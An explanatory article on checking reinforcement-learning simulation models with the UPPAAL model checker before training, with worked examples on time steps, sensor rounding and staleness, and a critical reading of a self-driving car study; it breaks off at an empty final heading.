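# Using model checking to find faults in simulation models before reinforcement learning

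## How a simulation model can be wrong, and what model checking does

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn more. Because trial and error with a real car or robot is slow and expensive, much of the training happens in simulation. The simulation uses an environment model (or simulation model), the program or formal description that determines what follows each action.

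A fault in the environment model is hard to detect during training because the learner has nothing to compare the model with. If a simulated distance sensor takes readings too rarely, or the physics advances in steps that are too long, the software usually reports no error and training continues. This is called a silent fault. It may make training slow, cause it to fail altogether, or produce a policy (the rule that picks an action in each situation) that works only in the faulty simulation.

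Model checking is an automatic search of a model's possible behaviours for a violation of a stated property, such as "the car never hits anything". It is one of the formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying software. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, survey the use of these methods on robots and argue that testing and simulation alone cannot establish that an autonomous robot is correct. Pre-analysis applies the same search to the environment model before training starts. Gu (2024), in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, tries this on a simulated self-driving car and criticises the usual training platforms for concentrating on learning algorithms and neglecting the correctness of the underlying models.

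### The training loop

*OpenAI Gym* (2016), the paper on an early and influential library of training environments, describes the usual reinforcement learning loop. At each step, the learner takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. An episode is a run of these steps from a starting point to an end, and the aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected total reward per episode.

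The observation comes from the state, which is everything the simulation needs to compute what happens next. For a car, that might be position, speed and heading. The learner may see only part of the state, or a distorted version of it, so the whole arrangement is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. It has rules for how state *s* and action *a* lead to a next state *s′*, what the learner observes in *s′*, and what reward it receives. The environment model supplies all of these rules. Wrong physics is a fault in the rule for *s′*, and a bad sensor is a fault in the rule for observations.

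*Gymnasium* (2024) describes a standard interface for training environments, in which the `reset` function begins an episode and the `step` function carries out an action. Only `step` moves the simulation forward, so the learner finds out the consequences of its actions through that function, including any that the simulation gets wrong.

### Four lengths of time

"Time step" is ambiguous in this field. One meaning is the integration step, the length of time the simulator advances its equations of motion in each update. A computer cannot calculate motion continuously, so it holds some quantities constant during a step, updates the rest, and repeats. For example, a car that accelerates from rest at 2 metres per second squared for 10 seconds covers 100 metres. A simulator that updates first the speed and then the position, in steps of *h* seconds, gives 100 + 10*h* metres. The result is 5 metres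 too far with steps of 0.5 seconds, and 5 centimetres too far with steps of 0.005 seconds.

The sensing period is the time between the controller's consecutive sensor readings. The decision period is the time between consecutive choices of action, which is the learner's time step. Episode length is how long the simulation runs before it restarts.

*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives typical values for small robots. The integration step is 0.005 seconds, and the policy picks a new action every four steps, or every 0.02 seconds. An episode lasts 10 seconds by default, which is 500 decisions and 2,000 integration steps.

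Isaac Lab, a robot simulator from NVIDIA, has separate settings for the integration step and for the number of integration steps per decision, called "decimation" in its documentation. People sometimes confuse the two. In *Is there a way to change the actions only after 150ms?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, hosei2 had an integration step of 0.05 seconds, wanted a new action every 0.15 seconds, and considered running the physics on only one step in three, which would have frozen the simulated world for two thirds of the steps. The reply pointed to the decimation setting, which should be 3, and added that an integration step of 0.05 seconds might itself reduce accuracy.

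| Length of time | If it is too long | If it is too short |
|---|---|---|
| Integration step | Simulated motion departs from the equations | The simulation runs slowly |
| Sensing period | The controller misses events between readings | The simulated sensor is faster than any real one |
| Decision period | The learner cannot react in time | Learning spends its effort on trivial behaviour |
| Episode length | Experience piles up after the outcome is settled | The goal is out of reach before the cut-off |

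The end of an episode can also mislead a learner. If a robot falls over, the episode has really ended, but if it is still walking when the 10 seconds run out, the episode has only been cut off. *Jaxnasium* (2026) describes a recent training library that uses separate signals for the two cases, as current versions of Gymnasium do. Many algorithms estimate the reward still to come. That estimate should be zero after a fall, but after a cut-off it should be the reward the robot would have earned by continuing. An algorithm that cannot distinguish the two cases will treat the cut-off like a fall and learn to expect no further reward.

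### Three kinds of sensor error

Suppose the true distance to the car ahead is 21.37 metres and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second.

Quantisation error comes from storing a continuous quantity with a limited number of digits. A controller that keeps one digit after the decimal point and drops the rest will store 21.37 metres as 21.3, an error of 7 centimetres. The error is always less than 10 centimetres. Gu points out that a better sensor doesn't remove it, because the software does the truncating.

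Staleness causes a different error, which extra digits do not reduce. Between two readings, the controller keeps using the old value while the world moves. At 10 metres per second and a sensing period of half a second, the stored distance is 5 metres too large by the time the next reading arrives. The error equals speed times the age of the reading, so it is zero when nothing moves and worst when a collision is near.

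Sensor noise is random error in a measurement, so two readings of the same distance might be 21.2 and 21.6. Averaging four independent readings halves the typical error, but collecting them takes time, and the earliest becomes outdated in the meantime. A designer who mistakes one kind of error for another can easily make the error worse.

Simulators often leave some of this out. *Isaac Lab* (2025), the technical report on NVIDIA's simulator, says it is unrealistic to assume, as is usual, that sensing and control happen in step with each other, and the simulator lets each sensor have its own update rate. But its simulated laser scanner computes every ray at a single instant, whereas a real rotating scanner captures different points at different moments, so the simulated scanner is better than the one on the robot. An error on one list can also cause an error on the other. The simulator calculates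 acceleration from the change in speed between steps, which adds noise to the readings at low physics rates even though the simulated sensor has no defect.

### Searching a small model

UPPAAL is a model checker for systems in which timing matters. Uppsala University and Aalborg University develop it jointly and released the first version in 1995 (Behrmann, David and Larsen, 2005, *A Tutorial on Uppaal*). Gu's driving study and a study of a bouncing ball both used it. Its query language is a simplified temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens along a run.

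A made-up delivery robot with six states is enough to show how the queries work.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Set off | Corridor |
| Corridor | Turn to the charging dock | Dock |
| Corridor | Drive to the doorway | Doorway |
| Dock | Drive back | Corridor |
| Doorway | Go through slowly | Delivered |
| Doorway | Go through fast | Crashed |
| Delivered | Stay | Delivered |
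| Crashed | Stay | Crashed |

A safety property states that something bad never happens, here that the robot never crashes. A reachability property states that some situation can come about, here that the robot can deliver its parcel. UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* expresses each such property with a pair of symbols. The first is either `A`, meaning "on all paths", or `E`, meaning "on at least one path". The second is either `[]`, meaning "in every state of the path", or `<>`, meaning "in some state of the path".

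| Query | In words | Answer | Run that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `A[] not Crashed` | No path ever includes a crash | False | Start, Corridor, Doorway, Crashed |
| `E[] not Crashed` | Some path never includes a crash | True | Start, Corridor, Dock, Corridor, Dock, and so on |
| `E<> Delivered` | Some path includes a delivery | True | Start, Corridor, Doorway, Delivered |

To test `A[] not Crashed`, the checker looks for a crash that the robot can reach. It keeps a list of the states found so far, which at first holds only Start. From Start it finds Corridor, and from Corridor it finds Dock and Doorway. Dock leads back to Corridor, which is already on the list. Doorway leads to Delivered and Crashed. Crashed violates the property, so the checker stops searching and traces its steps backwards to produce the counterexample, which is the run in the first row of the table. The checker needs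 only one bad state to disprove an `A[]` property, but it has to go through every reachable state to prove one.

The `E[]` answer should be read with some caution, because in the run that satisfies the query the robot moves between corridor and dock forever and delivers nothing. A model called BUGGY, in slides from Uppsala University, illustrates a related point. Its only states are "ok" and "error", and it can reach "error" but can also run forever without doing so. An `E<>` query checks a single state and ignores how the run got there. This doesn't hide crashes in the robot model, because nothing leaves Crashed and so a run that ends in a delivery cannot have crashed earlier. If the simulation continued after collisions, the modeller would need an extra variable to record them.

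If someone enters the wrong doorway width in the model, the simulated robot no longer fits, and going through slowly also ends in Crashed. `E[] not Crashed` still holds because the robot can avoid crashing by going to the dock. But `E<> Delivered` now fails, because the only states the checker can reach are Start, Corridor, Dock, Doorway and Crashed. Without that query, a learner could train in this environment for a week without ever receiving the reward for a delivery, and would probably learn to visit the dock instead.

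The same kind of search can also produce a shield, a set of permitted actions for each state that keeps the learner from violating a safety property. In the original robot model, the shield allows everything except going fast through the doorway, and the learner tries only the allowed actions. *CommonUppRoad* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which connects UPPAAL to a collection of driving scenarios, treats the problem as a game between the car and its surroundings, in which the car's actions must stay safe whatever the surroundings do. This is a much stronger requirement than `E[]`. If a person might step into the doorway at any moment and cause a crash at either speed, a crash-free run would still exist, which is enough for `E[]`, but the shield would have to keep the robot out of the doorway.

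### Proof and estimate

Ten variables with a hundred possible values each make 10²⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to list one by one. Symbolic model checking covers every behaviour by handling whole sets of states at once. UPPAAL's *Verifier* page calls these sets symbolic states. The tool represents them by constraints, so "speed between 0 and 5" is one item rather than many. UPPAAL's *Syntax of Symbolic Queries* describes an answer from this method as a "mathematically rigorous" proof. The method can take a lot of computing time. Gu reports that in CommonUppRoad the time needed to compute a safe strategy rose exponentially as the maximum driving time rose linearly.

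Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a property fails, rather than proving whether it can. It runs the model many times at random, counts the runs in which the property fails, and gives the estimate with a stated confidence. UPPAAL's *Semantics* describes a procedure in which each component of the model draws a random waiting time and the component with the shortest one moves first. The continuous variables advance over that time, and the tool then picks among the available transitions, with equal chances unless the modeller has set weights.

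The two methods can give very different results for the same model. Suppose the delivery robot chooses at random and goes through the doorway fast once in a thousand times. A symbolic search finds the crash immediately, because it ignores how likely a path is. A hundred random runs, each long enough to pass the doorway, would miss the crash about nine times out of ten. Even if a hundred runs produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Estimating a probability to within one percentage point at the same confidence takes about 18,400 runs by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound.

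The estimate also depends on the probabilities in the model, and UPPAAL's default of equal probabilities is not based on measurements of how drivers behave. Unlike symbolic checking, though, statistical checking accepts floating-point numbers and arbitrary equations of motion. It also suits sensor noise, which is probabilistic. A symbolic checker can only treat a noisy reading as any value within a set range, such as half a metre either side of the true value. Bell-shaped noise has no outer limit, so the modeller has to decide where to cut it off.

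### Clocks, continuous motion and undecidability

Continuous time is hard to search exhaustively because it has no smallest unit. Discretisation replaces it with ticks of fixed length, but the modeller must choose that length in advance, and the choice limits the accuracy of everything that follows. Alur and Dill (1994) avoid this problem in *A theory of timed automata*. A timed automaton is a state machine with a finite number of clocks that all run at the same rate. Its transitions can test the clocks and reset them to zero.

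Behrmann and colleagues use a lamp as their example. Pressing its button turns it on low and resets a clock *y*. A second press makes the lamp bright if *y* is still below 5 and turns it off otherwise. The second press can come at infinitely many moments, but these fall into only two groups with different results. Alur and Dill proved that the clock values of any timed automaton fall into finitely many such groups. A checker can therefore search them all and is certain to finish, although it may take very long.

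Modelling a car requires more than clocks. A hybrid automaton is a state machine whose variables also change continuously according to differential equations. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second with the valve in one position and rises by 1 to 3 centimetres per second with it in the other. The paper proves that reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata in general, which means that no algorithm can determine correctly and in finite time, for every hybrid automaton, whether it can reach a given state.

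The proof uses two-counter machines, which are simple programs that can raise, lower and test two whole numbers. Given enough time, they can compute anything that a computer can, and no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it halts. Henzinger and colleagues showed how to turn any of these programs into a hybrid automaton that reaches a certain state exactly when the program halts, so a general method for deciding reachability would also decide whether these programs halt. Reachability is undecidable even for a timed automaton with one added stopwatch, a clock that can pause and resume. Mitra points out in the lecture slides *Reachability analysis* that automatic verification of safety properties is therefore impossible for such a class of models as a whole.

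Some hybrid automata can still be tractable. Henzinger and colleagues identify a decidable class in which each variable changes at a rate within fixed bounds, the automaton never compares two variables whose rates have different bounds, and a variable is given a new value whenever the bounds on its rate change. A car that starts braking violates the last condition, because its speed continues from its previous value.

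So a modeller who wants an answer about a car has to approximate something. One option is to replace the true equations with bounds wide enough to contain them. If nothing in the wider model crashes, nothing in the original does either, but a crash in the wider model may be a false alarm, and a safe route through it may not exist in the original. Another option is to turn the continuous quantities into whole numbers and advance them in fixed steps. Gu does this for the car because UPPAAL's symbolic queries do not accept floating-point numbers. Statistical checking avoids that restriction but relies on numerical integration. According to UPPAAL's manual, such a simulation may never land exactly on a condition like *x* = 3.14, so the modeller should write a narrow interval instead. Each of these options brings into the checker's model some of the rounding, step sizes and simplifications that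 can make an environment model wrong.

### What a checker cannot see

A model checker checks whether a model satisfies a given set of properties. It cannot check on its own whether the model resembles the world. In the delivery robot example, if the modeller forgets that a fast robot can hit the door frame, going through fast also leads to Delivered in the model, and `A[] not Crashed` now passes with a full proof. A learner that gets more reward for quick deliveries will choose the fast option, and the physical robot will hit the frame.

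To catch this, someone has to know that crashes at that doorway are possible and write a query for them. `E<> Crashed` should be true of a faithful model, but here it is false. Behrmann and colleagues recommend reachability queries like this one as sanity checks while a model is being built. For example, a modeler working on a communication protocol can check whether the sender can send a message at all.

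Gu puts two descriptions of the same car into one model. One follows the car's continuous motion, and the other holds the rounded, periodically updated values that the controller uses. The checker estimates how often the two drift too far apart. This comparison treats the continuous description as the real car, but that description's equations could also be wrong, and the check would not detect the error.

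## A self-driving car model with explicit sensors and time steps

Gu's study extends CommonUppRoad, a tool that converts driving scenarios into models for UPPAAL. In the extended version, a user can set how often the car reads its sensors, how often it chooses an action, and how many digits of each reading it keeps.

### Turning a driving scenario into a UPPAAL model

CommonRoad is an open-source toolset for developing and testing automated driving, with almost 4,000 scenarios converted from real traffic. Each scenario is a structured text file that describes the lanes, the obstacles, the car's starting state and the area it has to reach. CommonRoad can check whether a finished route is drivable, but Gu and colleagues point out that it cannot guarantee that a route planner is safe.

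CommonUppRoad turns this file into a UPPAAL model, and the user needs to write only Python. The lanes, the stationary obstacles and the goal become constants, which do not add to the states that UPPAAL has to search. The model's `offroad()` function estimates where the car's corners are and checks that they lie within the lanes. Its `collide()` function covers each vehicle with circles and compares the shortest distance between their centres with a fixed safety margin.

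The learner can train in the same UPPAAL model that the checker searches, so nobody has to write a second model and keep the two consistent. CommonRoad's *external projects* page lists a converter between CommonRoad and UPPAAL.

Gu and colleagues tried the first version on ten scenarios, with a limit of ten time units and the car starting close to its goal. UPPAAL found a safe strategy in all ten. The slowest scenario, which had two moving obstacles near the car, took 29 seconds.

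That version used one period for both sensing and acting, so a user could not combine frequent readings with infrequent decisions. The car could turn at only one speed in each direction. Gu and colleagues left errors in perception to future work. If UPPAAL found no safe strategy, the tool returned only "no result". Gu notes that it was hard to tell whether a sensor error or the control logic was responsible. A user might spend days changing the car's actions when its distance readings were at fault.

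### The timer, the controller and the action chooser

A UPPAAL model consists of several state machines that run side by side and exchange signals. In Gu's model, a timer waits for a fixed time and then signals the controller either to read the sensors or to read them and then choose an action. Two constants set the sensing period and the decision period. With a sensing period of 1 and a decision period of 4, for example, the controller would read the sensors at times 1, 2, 3 and 4, and choose an action only after the reading at time 4.

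The sensor reading must come before the controller chooses its next action. The sensing function, `sense()`, calculates how far the car has moved since the last reading, assuming the car followed the same action the whole time. If the controller chose a new action first, `sense()` would apply that action to movement that had already happened.

Reading, deciding and acting take no time in the model because the timer passes through "urgent" locations, and UPPAAL does not let time advance while a state machine is in one. A real car takes time to process a camera image, and at 15 metres per second it travels 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second.

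When a decision is due, the controller picks a type of action, such as turning, and signals the action chooser. The action chooser picks a whole number between a lower and an upper limit to set how sharply the car turns. It does this in a "committed" location, which the model must leave before anything else can happen, so nothing interrupts the action.

The single arrow for this choice in the diagram represents a separate transition for every number in the range. The car can therefore have hundreds of turning speeds instead of two. Gu says these can count as continuous actions in practice, although their number is still finite.

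A longer list takes more work to search. Suppose the turning rate can range from −0.1 to 0.1 radians per second. It has three possible values with one digit after the decimal point and 2,001 with four. With four digits, two successive decisions have about 4 million combinations, and three have about 8 billion. In *Random numbers in UPPAAL*, a thread on the tool's discussion group, Mikučionis (2024) discourages selecting from many values for this reason and recommends looking for a better abstraction. A modeller who adds digits to make the readings more accurate may therefore have to give the actions a coarser scale.

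### The motion of the car and the obstacles

The car's motion is a hybrid automaton with five continuous variables.

| Variable | Rate of change |
|---|---|
| Position *x* | Speed × cosine of heading |
| Position *y* | Speed × sine of heading |
| Speed | Acceleration |
| Acceleration | Jerk, which the action sets |
| Heading | Turning rate, which the action sets |

Actions set the car's jerk (the rate at which its acceleration changes), so the car cannot stop instantly. An action changes the acceleration first, which then changes the speed.

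The turning rate does not depend on speed, so these equations would let a stationary car rotate, which a real car cannot do. `sense()` uses the same equations, so it has the same fault.

The five variables are hybrid clocks. UPPAAL keeps their actual values in statistical queries but abstracts them away in symbolic ones. To use both kinds of query on one model, the modeller must ensure that hybrid clocks don't determine which transitions are possible (UPPAAL's *Expressions*). A symbolic search therefore uses the whole numbers that the controller stores, not the car's continuous position, and any proof it produces is about those numbers.

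Obstacles are simpler, and each follows a trajectory from the scenario file, a series of waypoints with a speed and heading at each. An obstacle's position changes continuously, but its speed and heading jump to new values at every waypoint. Gu acknowledges that real vehicles do not move like this, but defends the simplification by arguing that the trajectory is fixed in advance and that a digital controller receives only separate readings anyway.

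How much this matters depends on how far apart the waypoints are. If a car brakes evenly from 15 to 10 metres per second between two waypoints one second apart, a model that moves it at the average speed gets its position wrong by at most about 0.6 metres. With the same change in speed over four seconds, the error could reach 2.5 metres. An obstacle on a fixed trajectory also does not brake or swerve when the self-driving car gets in its way, although a human driver probably would.

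### Storing real numbers as integers

The controller's values have to be integers because UPPAAL's symbolic queries do not work with floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for decimals. Gu says model checkers avoid floating-point numbers because they create far too many possible states and make calculations unstable. For example, two speeds that differ only in the twelfth digit count as different states, and subtracting two nearly equal numbers cancels the digits they share and leaves mostly rounding error.

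Gu's solution is to store each number as an integer together with a fixed scale. With base 10 and exponent −4, the scale is 10⁻⁴, and the model stores 2.12 as 21200:

2.12 = 21200 × 10⁻⁴

Only the integer changes while the model runs. The function `i2d` multiplies it by the scale to recover the decimal, and `d2i` divides a decimal by the scale to turn it back into an integer, dropping any digits beyond the fourth. With exponent −1, the model would store 2.12 as 21, which converts back to 2.1.

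Using more digits after the decimal point also reduces the largest value an integer can represent. By default, a UPPAAL integer can range from −32,768 to 32,767. With four digits after the decimal point, the largest value is 3.2767. A heading between −π and π radians just fits, but a position of 20 metres would need the integer 200,000, so the modeller has to declare a wider range. With one digit, the default range extends to more than 3 kilometres.

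A modeller who forgets this will find out, because UPPAAL stops the verification when a value goes out of range. Leaving a floating-point variable in the model is riskier, because the check itself would be faulty without any warning. According to the manual, the symbolic engine ignores such variables, "which can lead to unexpected results".

### How `sense()` updates the readings

Each time the controller reads its sensors, `sense()` goes through the following steps:

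1. It converts the stored integers for position, speed, acceleration and heading to decimals.
2. It divides the sensing period into equal integration steps. A constant called G sets the length of each step as a fraction of the period, so G = 0.5 gives two steps.
3. In each step, it updates the acceleration and heading, then the speed, and then the position.
4. It converts the results back to integers and stores them.

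Suppose a car is at position (0, 0) with a heading of 0, a speed of 10 metres per second and a constant acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. It is turning at 0.1 radians per second. The sensing period is 1 second and G is 0.5.

| Value after 1 second | Exact motion | Calculated by `sense()` | Stored with one digit | Stored with four digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position *x* (m) | 10.482 | 10.716 | 10.7 | 10.7159 |
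| Position *y* (m) | 0.533 | 0.811 | 0.8 | 0.8114 |
| Speed (m/s) | 11 | 11 | 11.0 | 11.0000 |
| Heading (rad) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1000 |

The calculated position is 23 centimetres too far forward and 28 centimetres too far to the side. Keeping only one digit changes it by less than 2 centimetres, so the integration step causes far more error here than the lost digits, and storing four digits would not correct it. Ten steps of 0.1 seconds would reduce both errors to about 5 centimetres.

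The length of an integration step is the sensing period multiplied by G. If a user doubles the sensing period without changing G, the integration step doubles too, so the user is also testing a coarser calculation of the motion. Halving G at the same time keeps the integration step the same length.

UPPAAL calculates the continuous version of the car's motion differently. According to UPPAAL's *Options Menu* page, version 5.0.0 uses an adaptive Runge–Kutta method, which samples the rates of change at several points within a step and adjusts the step size to keep the error within a set bound. Most of the 4.1 versions used fixed steps and a simpler method, much like the one in `sense()`. Gu used version 5.1.0-beta5. The difference helps with pre-analysis because two calculations with the same method and step could contain the same error and so agree.

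Despite its name, `sense()` calculates where the car should be now from the integers it stored last time, without taking a measurement, so rounding errors can accumulate. A real position sensor would take a fresh measurement each time, so an error in one reading would not carry over to the next.

Suppose a car moves at 0.9 metres per second with a heading of 0.1 radians and takes a reading every second. It drifts sideways by about 9 centimetres per second. UPPAAL's built-in function for converting decimals to integers drops extra digits instead of rounding, so if the model keeps one decimal place, the new sideways position of 0.09 metres is stored as 0. Every later calculation starts from 0 and gives the same result. After a minute the car is 5.4 metres to the side, but its stored sideways position is still 0. With four decimal places, the error after a minute would be at most 6 millimetres.

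Rounding to the nearest digit would reduce the error in this case but not remove it. The model would store 0.1 metres per reading instead of 0.09, so after a minute the car's stored position would be about 0.6 metres too far to the side.

### Lost digits

An error in the car's heading causes a position error that grows with the distance driven. Suppose the true heading is just under 0.1 radians, or almost 6 degrees, and the model truncates it to one decimal digit. The stored heading is then 0, so the heading error is almost 0.1 radians. After 20 metres, the stored position is off by about 20 × 0.1 = 2 metres sideways, enough to put the car in the wrong lane. With four decimal digits, the heading error is less than 0.0001 radians, and the sideways error after 20 metres is at most about 2 millimetres.

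For small angles, the sideways error is roughly the distance driven multiplied by the heading error. A modeller can use this to choose the number of digits. Keeping the sideways error within 10 centimetres over 20 metres requires a heading accurate to 0.005 radians. Three digits are enough, but two are not, because the heading error could then approach 0.01 radians.

A real car's computer would rarely lose this much precision. A 32-bit floating-point number can store a position of 20 metres to within about two thousandths of a millimetre. The errors of several centimetres come from the integers that symbolic checking requires. They still matter for a learner that trains in this model, because it learns from the same integers.

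### Missed frames

The stored values change only when a new reading is taken, so a check that uses them can miss a collision that begins and ends between readings. Gu gives the example of a lane change in which the car and the obstacle are apart in every recorded frame, although they could have collided between frames.

Suppose two vehicles approach each other at a closing speed of 15 metres per second and the sensing period is 2 seconds. Their relative position changes by 15 × 2 = 30 metres between readings. Suppose also that they count as colliding from 5 metres before they meet to 5 metres after. If they are 18 metres before the meeting point at one reading, they are 12 metres past it at the next. Both readings are outside the collision zone, so `collide()` reports nothing, even though the vehicles have driven through each other.

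To rule this out, the distance between readings must not exceed the length of the zone. If the closing speed is *v*, the sensing period is *T* and the zone has length *L*, the condition is:

*v* × *T* ≤ *L*

If *vT* is greater than *L*, the zone can fit between two readings. Otherwise, at least one reading must land in the zone or on its edge. In this example, the sensing period can be at most 10 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.67 seconds. The table shows how often randomly timed readings would miss the collision.

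| Sensing period | Distance between readings | Collisions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 30 m | 67% |
| 1 second | 15 m | 33% |
| 0.67 seconds | 10 m | None |
| 0.5 seconds | 7.5 m | None |

Gu's study uses abstract time units, so these figures in seconds do not apply directly to its settings.

The condition also assumes that the vehicles pass through the full length of the zone. If the zone is a circle with a radius of 5 metres and one vehicle passes 4 metres to the side of the other, its path through the circle is only 6 metres long. At a closing speed of 15 metres per second, the sensing period then has to be 0.4 seconds or less. A vehicle that barely touches the edge could be missed however short the sensing period is. The usual remedy is to check a wider circle. At the same closing speed and a sensing period of 0.5 seconds, a circle with a radius of 6.25 metres is wide enough to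 detect every straight path that enters the original one. With a sensing period of 2 seconds, the radius would have to be almost 16 metres, and the car would treat many harmless situations as dangerous.

### What "sensor accuracy" means here

In Gu's experiment, "sensor accuracy" refers to the number of digits in the readings and their timing. `sense()` contains no random error, so the same stored values and action always produce the same reading. Nothing blocks the sensor's view, and it has no maximum range.

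Gu and colleagues say that UPPAAL can model perception errors that occur at random or in the worst possible way. Gu also says that a user can easily add random behaviour to the obstacles, such as an uncertain speed due to faulty sensors, but leaves it out of the study. The reported experiment therefore cannot show how much sensor noise the car could tolerate.

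## Checking the car model before training: the queries and the results

Gu proposes running four queries on the car model before training. In the table, `!` means "not", `&&` means "and", and `MAXT` is the time limit for one drive.

| Name | Query | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | `Pr[<=MAXT](<> fabs(cv - i2d(iv)) >= THD)` | How likely is a stored value to stray too far from the true one? |
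| Safe path | `E[] !collide() && !offroad()` | Can the car stay safe at all? |
| Goal | `E<> !collide() && !offroad() && goal()` | Can it reach its destination safely? |
| Shield | `strategy safe = control: A[] !collide() && !offroad()` | Can it stay safe whatever the other vehicles do? |

### Comparing stored values with true ones

The sensor-error query compares `cv`, a continuous quantity from the car's motion, with `iv`, the integer the controller stores for it. UPPAAL simulates many drives and estimates the probability that the two differ by at least `THD` at some point before the time limit. In Gu's example, the quantity is the distance to the car in front. If the stored distance is often far from the true one, the readings are probably too infrequent and the controller could miss a collision.

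The user has to choose the threshold and decide how high a probability to tolerate. The threshold has to allow for the stored value going out of date between readings. At 10 metres per second with one reading per second, the difference between the two values would exceed a threshold of 1 metre in every drive, however many digits the model keeps. To isolate rounding errors, the modeller would have to compare the values only at the moment of a reading.

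The probability covers the whole drive, so it also depends on the time limit. An error with a 1% chance of occurring each second would affect about 10% of ten-second drives and 45% of one-minute drives. The probabilities for two models are comparable only if their drives last equally long.

UPPAAL's default settings give a quick but rough estimate. According to UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals* page, the tool may need 411 runs when the probability is near one half but can stop after 72 when it is close to zero. If none of those 72 runs shows the error, this means only that its probability is probably below 5%, so a user concerned about rarer errors needs to set a narrower interval. UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries* also describes a hypothesis test, which needs fewer runs if the user only wants to know whether the probability is above or below a certain level.

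### Looking for a safe path to the goal

The safe-path query checks whether the car has at least one path on which it never collides or leaves the road. A car that stops before the junction and stays there satisfies it. The query fails only if every path leads to a collision or off the road, for instance because the car starts too close to a parked lorry to brake in time.

The goal query adds the destination but, like any `E<>` query, does not check how the car got there. A path on which the car drives through another vehicle and then reaches the goal would satisfy the query unless the model stops after a collision or records it. In Gu and colleagues' description, `collide()` measures only the current distance between vehicles, and they mention no record of earlier collisions.

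The simplest repair is to add a variable, say `crashed`, that becomes true when the car first collides or leaves the road and then stays true. The query becomes `E<> goal() && !crashed`. Another option is to compute the shield first and search for the goal only along paths it permits, since these contain no collisions.

A third repair uses the "until" operator in UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*. If `ok` stands for "no collision and on the road", then `control: A[ ok U (ok && goal()) ]` makes UPPAAL search for a strategy that keeps the car safe until it reaches the goal. This is a harder test than Gu's goal query because the strategy has to work whatever the other vehicles do.

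Because of this weakness, the goal query can pass even when the model contains no safe route. If the query fails, however, the car cannot reach the goal even by driving through obstacles, so there is certainly no safe route in the model. Gu mainly wants the query for such failures, because they show that training in the current model would be pointless.

### Asking for a shield

The search for a shield is exhaustive, so UPPAAL will find one if it exists in the model, given enough time and memory.

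If every obstacle follows one fixed trajectory and nothing else in the model varies, the car can follow the safe path every time, so a shield exists whenever a safe path does. The two queries can give different answers only if the car's surroundings can behave in more than one way.

A shield permits every safe action, including unhelpful ones. In Gu's example, a car waits at an intersection until just before the time limit and then turns. According to UPPAAL's documentation, such a permissive strategy does not account for progress and may include infinite loops. Training is then needed to find which permitted actions get the car to its destination.

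### Which failure points to which repair

| Result | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Large sensor errors are too likely | The stored readings are inaccurate | Digits or sensing period |
| No safe path, or no path to the goal | The car has too few options | Decision period, actions or time limit |
| Both paths exist, but no shield does | Other vehicles can force the car off its path | The car's behaviour or the decision period |
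| A shield exists | None found | Nothing, so training can start |

The sensor-error query comes first because it is the only one that uses the car's continuous motion, while the other three use the stored integers. If those integers are wrong, even a path proven safe may be unsafe for the car, so Gu sees no point in running the remaining queries.

Gu writes that training is unnecessary if no safe path exists. But a negative answer doesn't prove that the driving task is impossible, because the model may give the car too few actions. Suppose a car can turn at no more than 0.1 radians per second and has 10 seconds to reach its goal. It can turn by at most 1 radian, or about 57 degrees, so it cannot complete a 90-degree left turn at an ordinary junction. A limit of 16 seconds would give it enough time, but at 10 metres per second its turning circle would have a radius of 100 metres, so it would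 also have to slow down or turn more sharply.

The decision period can cause the same problem. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and chooses an action every 2 seconds covers 20 metres between decisions. If it keeps a steady speed and has to start turning within a particular 5-metre stretch of road, it will pass through that stretch without making a decision for three out of four starting positions.

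To find the cause, the modeller can change one setting at a time and repeat the query. Halving the decision period keeps all the car's existing plans, because the car can choose the same action twice in a row. If a plan appears after this change alone, the old decision period was too long.

Shorter decision periods also make the search larger, so Gu suggests starting with a long decision period while keeping the sensing period normal. If a shield exists, the user can divide the drive at its decision points and use reinforcement learning to refine each part separately.

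### The left-turn experiment

Gu tests part of this procedure on a single scenario. The car has to enter an intersection, turn left and drive to a goal area while another vehicle moves nearby. A distance below `TD` counts as a collision, and a distance below 3 × `TD` counts as unsafe.

Gu deliberately introduced two faults, one at a time. The first reduced the number of decimal places from four to one, and the second increased the sensing period from one time unit to two. UPPAAL computed a shield and simulated 100 drives under it in each setting.

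| Digits after the decimal point | Sensing period | Distance to the obstacle in 100 drives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Sometimes below 3 × `TD` |
| 4 | 2 | Sometimes below 3 × `TD` |
| 4 | 1 | Never below 3 × `TD` |

Gu concluded that the first two settings were inadequate and used the third for training.

It is less clear that the shield itself failed. The shield is meant to prevent collisions, which are defined as distances below `TD`. It would therefore permit a distance of 2 × `TD`, even though that is in the unsafe range. A drive in which the distance fell below `TD` would be much stronger evidence of a shield failure, but Gu does not report whether there was one.

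Gu plots the distances but doesn't count the drives that crossed the line. One crossing shows that the car can get that close, but comparing the settings requires the count. If five of the 100 drives had crossed the line in one setting and none in another, the difference would narrowly miss the usual 5% significance level in a two-sided Fisher's exact test, while six crossings against none would reach it.

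Gu also lists a query for the probability of getting too close, but its inequality seems to be reversed. As printed, the query checks whether the distance is ever *at least* 3 × `TD`. Any drive that starts well away from the obstacle satisfies this, so the probability would be close to 100% in every setting. The paper gives no result for this query.

Each fault may also have changed more than one thing. The number of digits affects both how finely the car can choose its actions and how accurately it stores its readings. Doubling the sensing period also doubles the integration step unless the user halves G. The experiment shows that these settings matter, but not which of their effects is responsible.

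### Why a proven shield can fail

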